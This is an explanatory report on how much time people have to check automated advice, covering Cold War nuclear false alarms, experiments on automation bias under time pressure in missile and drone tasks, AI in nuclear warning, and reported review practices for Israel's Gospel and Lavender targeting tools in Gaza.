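The leader gets only part of the warning time. In the American system of 1980, duty officers at four command posts first compared their data in a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a "missile attack conference" brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one. If warning starts with 25 minutes left, assessment takes six minutes, as in a 1979 false alarm, and the president takes seven to decide, 12 minutes remain for finding and briefing the president, sending the order and launching the missiles. If the attacking missile came from a submarine, assessment alone could use up all the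 warning time.

A country's own plans determine whether its leader must decide how to respond during the missiles' flight time, which depends on the attacker. The United States keeps an option to launch its land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. Wright (2015) argues in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the country does not need this option, because its submarines would still carry more than a thousand warheads even if every land-based missile were destroyed. Defenders of the option reply that Russia might be tempted to strike first if it could destroy those missiles in their silos.

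According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, an alarm could lead Soviet leaders to send a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig adds that warning satellites did not significantly lengthen the time for a decision. The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its weapons to survive an attack. By one Soviet estimate, about 15 percent of its mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets.

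### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A new satellite system had reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it reported four more. As Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and his instructions were to base his decision on the computer. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He put his chances of being right at 50-50, and learned he was right when 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

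Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He had heard repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he said in an interview cited in Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He was also suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so cleanly. Finally, ground radar had not confirmed a launch, and he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he trusted the radars more than the satellites.

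At first, the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence against an attack, because an American missile would not have risen above the radars' horizon until about halfway through its flight. Petrov therefore relied mainly on his idea of how the United States would start a war and on his distrust of a new machine. Both happened to be sound. But if the system had reported hundreds of launches instead of five, the same idea of how a war would start would have suggested a real attack, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched by mistake.

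The probable cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line that night, which could have produced such a reflection. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce these reflections.

Whether Petrov prevented a war is uncertain. The BBC says a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if he had reported an attack. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars anyway, and the procedure Podvig describes supports this view. The evidence for both views is thin because almost no Soviet documents on such accidents are available. Petrov may not have controlled whether his superiors heard of the alarm. Forden and colleagues think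 the system may have forwarded it automatically, because in Petrov's later account the General Staff seem to have been calling him.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American false alarms are better documented. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the sensor data and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon and in Maryland, and to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

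| Date | False report | Cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile, off Oregon | A spent rocket falling from orbit | One of three West Coast radars reported it |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data on the live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A faulty computer chip | No sensor reports, and displays that disagreed |
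| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at one post, 6 at another | The same chip | The same |

The October alarm was small but left little time to respond. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar had reported the launch "with high confidence". The phone call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

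The November alarm was the most convincing, because someone had designed the data to look like a real attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while working radars showed none. The officers dismissed the threat in under six minutes, but by then fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

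Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Forden and Wright both write that missile crews received a warning, and Wright adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown's report was partly meant to reassure, and it ends with points to stress to Congress and the press. The cause is also less certain than in the usual account, in which a technician loaded a training tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

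The 1980 alarms had a simpler cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the error in the messages they were sending.

Less than two minutes after the first false display on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that it did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, to save the aircraft if the attack was real. Later the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, but they did not close the threat assessment conference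 until 32 minutes after the first display. In a real attack, the missiles would have arrived by then. Engineers installed a program to prevent a repeat, but it failed on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

One story suggests that an alarm can look very different to people further from the sensors. Gates recounts that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and Forden puts the November one shortly before nine. If June is right, the duty officers suspected from the beginning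 that the alarm was false, while Brzezinski was preparing for an all-out attack. They could see on their displays that the sensors had detected nothing, but he knew only the missile counts he was given by telephone.

### What caught the errors

Independent sensors did the most to expose false alarms in the American cases. They also helped in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American submarine-launched missile on Russian radar, but Russian satellites showed no launch from the American missile fields. Forden credits satellites with resolving three of the four most serious alarms. In the other, in 1983, the satellites themselves were wrong. A second sensor helps most when it works on a different principle from the first, because radar is not affected by the sunlight that can cause a false reading in an infrared detector.

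The conferences made officers compare what they saw, but calling one also triggered other actions. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of the threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater write that it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and that the duty officer had called the conference partly to end the incident.

One officer's doubt was crucial only in 1983, when the better evidence had not yet arrived. Wright notes that low tension also helped the Americans in November 1979. The same display might have seemed more believable weeks later, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

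Doubting a warning can also be dangerous, because the attack may be real. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, as an enemy might arrange.

### Would faster analysis help?

One argument for using AI in attack warning is that it could give the president more time to decide. Cutting a six-minute assessment to one minute could add five minutes, which might double the time for the decision. Software could also compare more sensors than a person can and recognise harmless patterns, such as sunlight on clouds. Computers are indispensable to warning, as Hart and Goldwater acknowledged in 1980. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that AI could give commanders more time and reduce their mental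 load, but expects it also to speed up war and make people defer to machines.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that using AI to detect a nuclear attack would save time. In their scenario, a program with an excellent test record reports incoming missiles. Officers can tell from the record how often the program errs on average, but not whether it is wrong this time. It may also make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning may be too opaque to follow. Because the stakes are so high, officers must check the report, which may take more time than the program saved. The paper also describes a legal danger, since a state that retaliates against an attack that never happened would have to plead an honest mistake.

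Their argument comes down to a subtraction:

minutes gained = minutes saved in analysis − extra minutes spent checking

If the program saves five minutes and officers need three to check its assessment, the leader gains two minutes, but if they need eight, the leader loses three. Officers cannot check an opaque assessment that arrives with two minutes left, so the leader must either trust it or ignore it.

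How much is lost depends on how officers check. They can notice that no satellite or radar has detected a missile even if they do not understand a program's reasoning. In 1979 that check took about a minute, and officers can also do it while the program runs. The danger is greater if the program merges all the sensor data into one verdict and the separate displays disappear, because reviewers then have nothing independent to compare the verdict with.

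As with Patriot, even a tiny error rate matters when real attacks are rare. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on detections of possible threats to North America, or about 98 a year. None of the detections was a real attack. At that rate, a program that wrongly called one in a thousand of them an attack would have produced a false warning about once a decade.

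Speed would have made little difference in the historical cases. In June 1980, a simple program that compared outgoing messages with the sensor data could have exposed the fault at once, and NORAD later added such checks. In November 1979, a program that read the simulated attack as live data might have confirmed the attack faster. In 1983, faster computing would not have brought a missile above the radar horizon any sooner. Better recognition of reflections would have helped Petrov, and Soviet engineers later added it, but only after they learned from the false alarm what to look for.

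Automating nuclear command could guarantee retaliation, which could deter an enemy from trying to kill the leadership first and spare leaders from having to launch on a warning alone. The Soviet Perimeter system served this purpose with rockets that could broadcast launch orders if the leadership was dead. Podvig reports that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but the idea lacked support, and the system always relied on someone in the chain of command to assess the situation.

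### Promises to keep the decision human

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the annual US defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. This wording covers what happens after the president decides. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. An officer who passes on a machine's conclusion without being able to test it could still satisfy that promise.

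In 2026, Amoroso and colleagues found that the major nuclear powers still appeared to agree that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, these states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect preparations for them or select a response. A leader could therefore keep a promise of human control while relying on AI for both the warning and the options to choose from.

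Russia's doctrine shows why the warning matters. Since 2020 it has explicitly allowed nuclear use after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. A revision published three days after the Biden–Xi statement extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep adversaries guessing, and that Russia probably still follows its old practice of waiting. But if a leader acted on such data, a promise about who decides would not cover who or what had judged the data reliable.

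A promise only that people will decide whether to launch would have been kept in 1983 whatever Petrov had told his superiors. After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command adopted a more useful kind of rule, which required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data received directly from the sensors before sending crews to their bombers. A similar rule for AI would require that the people who assess an attack receive separate sensor data along with the program's conclusion. Other countries would find it hard to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its warning system.

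## Missile-retargeting experiments under time pressure

Accident investigations cannot show what a crew would have done with more time, but researchers can give people the same problem with different time limits and record how often they follow a machine's advice. In several tasks, people under time pressure used machine advice more, but the evidence that they accepted more wrong advice is mixed. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the common one that hurry makes people trust machines too much.

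### Choosing a Tomahawk to redirect

Some of the early military work came from a US Navy plan for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia studied how much of the retargeting to automate. As they explain in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, the Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. Some would circle until a new target appeared, such as a missile launcher that reveals its position by transmitting. An operator would then have to decide which missile to divert. Nobody had done this job before, so there were no experienced operators to study.

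Cummings and Guerlain divide the decision into two steps. The first is to find the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead for the new target. A computer can do this by fixed rules, while a person would struggle to do it for 128 missiles. The second is to choose the best of those candidates, which may depend on facts the computer doesn't have. For example, an intelligence agency may expect another target to appear soon, or one missile's radio link may be failing.

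The researchers considered both management by consent and management by exception for the final decision to redirect a missile. They feared that under either one, an operator who had skipped the earlier reasoning would accept the computer's choice whether or not it was right. Their experiment tested whether the computer should recommend a missile at all, and did not compare the two approaches.

Sixty-four undergraduates took part after about 90 minutes of training and a quiz that six others failed. Each student solved two problems using a printed table with missiles down the side and targets across the top. The cells showed the time left to divert each missile. In one problem, shaded circles also ranked three candidate missiles from worst to best. For half the students, this ranking was wrong because they had intelligence that the formula could not take into account.

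The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. The ranking made no significant difference overall to how often they chose correctly, but they made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain take this as a sign of automation bias but say it does not prove cause and effect. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder regardless of the ranking. The experiment shows that advice can speed up decisions, but because it did not vary time pressure, it does not show that time pressure makes people follow advice.

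The designers responded by minimising automation where judgment mattered most, in choosing a missile. In the next prototype, the computer found and displayed the candidates by itself (level 7 on the ten-level scale) but gave no help in choosing among them (level 1). They considered this prudent for a new weapon with no experienced users, and planned to reconsider computer recommendations after more testing. They also cited an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given correct computer advice did better than those given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse.

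This design removes the temptation to accept a recommended missile, but operators can still make errors of omission because they depend on the computer for the list of candidates.

### Vetoing a drone's shot

Cummings did test management by exception in a later experiment with simulated armed drones (Cummings and Mitchell, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*). Each participant supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences, using one of four versions of the software.

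| Version | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text | Planned, armed and fired |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | Planned, armed and fired |
| Active | Also predicted busy periods and suggested changes to relieve them | Took or ignored the suggestions, armed and fired |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself | Planned, and could veto each action in the 30 seconds or less before it |

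Only 12 people took part, three for each version. They included students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Some of these events removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the change could destroy something that was no longer a target.

Together, participants destroyed one wrong target in the slower session and seven in the faster one. Each person had about two chances to make this error in the slower session and about three in the faster one, so the error rate rose from roughly 4 percent to 19 percent, a statistically significant increase.

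The evidence against the veto arrangement is weaker. Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias because super-active operators answered questions about the current situation best, yet destroyed more wrong targets than passive or active operators. But so did manual operators, who fired every weapon themselves. With three people per version, none of these differences was statistically significant. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in the full study, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, that the super-active version did best on several other measures. A force that looked only at targets hit and time saved might choose that version and overlook the wrong strikes.

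According to Cummings and Mitchell, the active version is the closest of the four to management by consent, although its operators still had to fire the weapons themselves. It produced the lowest scores in the faster session because its operators, who could see predictions of future busy periods, made many requests to headquarters to postpone strikes and neglected more urgent tasks. The option to slow the tempo therefore added to their burden. Headquarters almost always agreed to requests made 15 minutes ahead, but never to those made at the last moment. One overloaded operator instead concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four and missed six.

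### New orders with 90 seconds left

A strike-planning experiment at MIT changed the time pressure partway through a task. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) asked people to assign ship-launched Tomahawks to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants also had to favour high-priority missions, missiles with a good chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. They could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements, but the researchers warned that it was probably not the best available.

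Eighteen people, mostly MIT students, took part, and software faults left usable data from 16. Participants had five minutes to make each of two plans. In one run, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan.

Participants called on the computer more often in the run with new orders. The odds of making more calls doubled, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.42, so the true effect could range from slight to large. If half of a group would use a tool without time pressure, doubling the odds would raise that share to two-thirds rather than to the whole group.

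Neither the quality of the plans nor the participants' problem-solving strategies differed significantly between the runs. The researchers measured strategy by counting three recurring sequences of mouse actions, such as browsing, evaluating and selecting, which made up about 85 percent of all interactions. With 16 participants, however, they could easily have missed a moderate change.

The researchers attribute the extra calls to time pressure, and they checked that participants had used the computer about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both runs. But the new orders also created a second planning problem. A participant who always asked the computer for one plan per problem would have called it twice in the run with new orders and once in the other, without relying on it more. A third run, with the same new orders and plenty of time, could have separated the two explanations.

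### Why more use is not too much trust

Even if time pressure caused the extra calls, they would not be evidence of automation bias. Whether a person relies too much on a program depends on how well they would do alone in the same amount of time. Suppose a planner chooses the right missile 85 percent of the time with five minutes to think and 60 percent of the time with 90 seconds, while a program is right 75 percent of the time. A planner who cannot tell which suggestions are wrong would do best to ignore the program when there are five minutes and follow it when there are 90 seconds. The planner would then go from never using the program to always using it, without trusting it too much.

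Boussemart and colleagues' observations fit this reasoning. The participant with the best score under time pressure asked the computer for a plan after the new orders arrived, then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Participants who had refused to use the computer because they thought they could do better seemed to suffer most from the change. Others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore also lead people to underuse a helpful tool.

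Two studies of simulated tasks also found that time pressure can improve how people use a highly reliable aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a drone simulation depended more on a detection aid when they had less time, which improved their results if the aid was highly reliable. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, which in effect reduced their algorithm aversion, they followed the aid and did as well as it would have alone, or better.

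To measure excessive trust, researchers have to give people some wrong advice and see whether they accept more of it when time is short.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The study closest to missile retargeting is Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a program's advice on the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. They detected fewer of the program's errors when they had 12 seconds, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

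*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that time pressure did not make people depend more on a screening aid. In the experiment, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either five or ten seconds per bag. They had advice on half of the bags from an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 90.4 percent with ten seconds to 83.7 percent with five, but they had little reason to depend more on the aid, since even with five seconds they were about as accurate as it was. The researchers note that the studies that did find greater dependence had used much tighter deadlines.

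*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a better aid. In it, 129 people judged whether two photographs, displayed for two, five or ten seconds, showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

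| Viewing time | Answers changed after advice | Final accuracy | Relative fall in accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

People changed their answers significantly more often after two seconds of viewing than after ten. Many of these changes were useful, because people's first answers were worse after two seconds and the system usually corrected them. The last column suggests that wrong advice also did more harm when viewing time was short, but that difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each time limit, too few for a firm conclusion. An earlier experiment by the same researchers showed the same pattern without significant effects, and they thought its task had been too easy.

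At every time limit, people using the system were much less accurate than the system alone. They accepted some of its errors and rejected many of its correct answers. A person in the loop can therefore make results worse in two ways, and a deadline may affect each differently.

### Four possible mechanisms

Time pressure might increase reliance in at least four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

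Under time pressure, people may accept advice because they cannot finish checking it. In the 2021 luggage experiment, participants uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they had searched. When a bag contained no weapon, participants searched less of it if they had only five seconds, and also if they had the aid. But the deadline did not increase the aid's effect on searching. Hua and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which people with an aid did search X-rays less under time pressure.

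Their own experiment shows that a deadline can also matter before any advice arrives. Participants had unlimited time to give a final answer, but they could no longer see the photographs, so nobody could check the advice against them, however long the viewing time had been. Shorter viewing could therefore increase reliance on the advice only by weakening the first impression. Participants who said their first answer was a guess switched to wrong advice 33 percent of the time and to correct advice 30 percent of the time. Among those who were "definitely" sure, both figures were 6.7 percent. Participants seem to have decided whether to switch based on their own confidence, with little ability to tell good advice from bad.

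A heavy workload may lead a person to hand some tasks to the machine even if no single deadline is short. The drone experiment is the best test because its sessions were equally long but one contained almost twice as many unexpected events. Wrong strikes increased in the busier session, but they also occurred among operators who had no advice, so overload can cause the same error without trust in a machine. The strike-planning experiment cannot isolate workload because its new orders both added work and reduced the remaining time. Researchers would need to vary the number of tasks and the time for each task separately. If workload is the main cause, more staff or fewer targets would help more than a longer deadline for each decision.

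An operator may have time to check but look only at what the software highlights. In the drone experiment, operators were notified that a target was off the list by a red message with a sound, in a chat window separate from the timeline, but they still let strikes on such targets go ahead. Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones waited for instructions. In the faster session, 72 percent of the waiting time occurred because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention, and 11 percent because the operator was busy with another drone.

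The luggage experiment offers cleaner evidence that time pressure narrows attention. Most of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds per bag, participants found weapons equally well in any location, but with five seconds they were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when a weapon was in an unusual place. This drop occurred with and without the aid, so people were concentrating on where they expected a weapon rather than on the machine's advice. Researchers could test the effect of a display directly by showing some participants contradictory evidence beside the recommendation and others the same evidence on another screen, while tracking their eye movements.

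People who see an answer first may anchor on it, adjusting their judgment too little. Researchers can test this by changing whether advice comes before or after people make their own inspection, as Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey did in two luggage-screening experiments published in 2022. Participants had 4.5 or nine seconds per image. When the advice came first, the shorter deadline reduced accuracy with or without an aid. When the advice came after people had inspected the bag, the shorter deadline reduced accuracy only for those without an aid. This fits anchoring, but it could also mean that late advice corrects hurried mistakes. Time pressure did not improve overall results in either experiment.

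Participants in the face-matching experiment answered before they saw any advice and still changed their answers to match wrong advice, so anchoring on a machine's suggestion cannot be the whole explanation. A headquarters could still ask officers to record their own judgment before they see the software's. This would take longer, and it works only if the officers have separate evidence to judge from.

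### From students to combat

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and Boussemart and colleagues caution that Navy strike planners might behave differently from their sample. Trained officers might rely on advice less, because they are better at the task without help, but they might also rely on it more. An experienced US Air Force officer in the MIT strike-planning experiment said that his training had taught him to trust computer-made plans, much as the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system.

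Professional skill does not remove the problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots in eight simulated descents. The pilots had to approve what the automation proposed in response to air traffic control's instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the instructions or in how the automation carried them out. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Of all these experiments, this one most closely resembles an officer approving a machine's proposal.

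Researchers can recruit senior officers too. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) reports on 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force in 74 simulated air-defence sessions. The study examined how complete the commanders' information was, not machine advice. More recently, Salatino and colleagues tested machine advice on 36 Belgian cadets and officers, who had 4 or 15 seconds for each decision.

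The direction of these effects will probably carry over to combat better than their size. Participants were in no danger, and the best strike planner at MIT won a $60 gift certificate. Participants in the face-matching study also knew exactly how accurate their system was, which a crew using new software against a deceptive enemy does not know.

Errors were also far more common in the laboratory than they would be in a good military system. The advice was wrong in 8 percent of the face-matching trials, 15 percent of the aided luggage trials and half of the Tomahawk problems with a ranking. If a targeting program is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 20 a day, the officer will see a wrong one about every 50 days. An hour-long laboratory session cannot show how carefully the officer would still check recommendations after weeks without an error.

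## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The volunteers in these experiments had seconds to accept or reject advice about imaginary missiles and drones. Israeli intelligence officers have described equally short reviews of advice about whom to kill in the war in Gaza. The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with an intense bombing campaign and used two programs to help find targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects, while Lavender deals with people.

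Most of what outsiders know about these programs comes from officers who spoke anonymously, because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. The IDF disputes much of what they say. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

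### What the tools do

Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests which objects an analyst should examine, according to the IDF (2024). The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reported in December 2024 that Gospel is built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. A former officer said that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets Gospel's suggestions, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the "target bank", a stored list of places and people to attack.

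Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender uses positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on known militants and on a much larger population whose status nobody has checked. The program finds features that the militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. These may include being in a chat group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, which people fleeing a war also do. Officers choose the score above which someone counts as a potential target.

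A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks mobile phones and alerts an officer when a listed person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

The table follows the process as the officers describe it.

| Step | What software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Rating people | Scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | Whose data to train it on, and what score made someone a target |
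| Confirming a suspect | In some units, flagged calls from phones near their owners' homes | How much evidence was enough |
| Finding the suspect | Sent an alert when the suspect came home | Whom to track |
| Estimating civilian deaths | Estimated how many residents had stayed in the area | How many deaths to accept |
| Striking | Helped with planning | Whether to attack, and with which bomb |

People approved the strikes, so Gospel and Lavender were decision support with a human in the loop. The dispute is about how much those people checked before approving each strike.

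### The twenty-second claim

An investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call made Lavender widely known in April 2024. The investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said that about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The investigation's three best-known figures came from different sources and are not equally reliable.

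Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer, identified in the article as B., said this number was a peak and that it changed with "where you set the bar". The figure therefore counts potential targets at one setting, not people Israel attacked.

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, and the article quotes nobody else on how long this took. He used the time to check that the person was a man, for example by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A separate examination of likely civilian deaths followed. Other officers agreed that the check for a male target was the only one required for junior suspects.

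Army intelligence staff estimated the 10 percent error rate by checking whether Lavender had correctly linked people to Hamas in a random sample of several hundred it had selected. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would mean that the true rate could be between about 7 and 14 percent. The rate also depended on who counted as a member of Hamas. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the program more likely to select other civilians. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, among whom errors were probably more common.

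Even a correct rating could lead the army to bomb the wrong man. B. said that in one common mistake, a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person at home. A sample that checked only whether the listed person belonged to Hamas would have missed this error.

The officers' accounts partly conflict. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the wide use of Lavender's lists. Another said that, a few weeks into the war, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. They may have been describing different units.

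### The military's account

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people it could attack. In the full statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

This denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and +972 Magazine quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Lavender could be a database that stores ratings calculated by another program,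 but no outsider has confirmed this.

In its longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF says a trained analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then considers legal and other advice before deciding whether to strike. The IDF also says that each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm, and that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for identifying a target.

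These are rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if some units broke the rules or satisfied them with a very brief check. The IDF has published no figures in this account on how long analysts spent or how many suggestions they rejected. Such figures would be the most useful evidence against the officers' claims.

### What later reporting added

Later investigations found that practice varied widely. According to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets, and vetting a suggestion took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a rating from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One officer told the newspaper that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person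 familiar with the work said soldiers at times had to confirm only that the target was male, which supports B.'s account.

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). The article reports that some officers would confirm a suspect only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

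Together, these reports make it likely that some reviews were as short as B. said, but twenty seconds was not the standard for the whole campaign. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), Katrina Manson reports that American officials who studied Israel's methods found them different from their own. The officials thought Israel had stayed within the laws of war, although its forces were "leaning in towards autonomous processes".

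### Applying the review arithmetic

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking was possible. The table assumes that all 300 soldiers spent eight hours a day solely on reviewing Lavender's list, that one soldier reviewed each person, and that the list stayed at 37,000 people.

| Review per person | Total reviewer-hours | Time for 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
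| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 0.8 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

In reality the soldiers also had buildings to vet, and information about people's whereabouts soon went out of date. If only 100 soldiers had reviewed the list, spending an hour on each person listed would have taken them 46 days. They could still have reviewed everyone for an hour within the first two months, though this would have meant fewer strikes in the first weeks.

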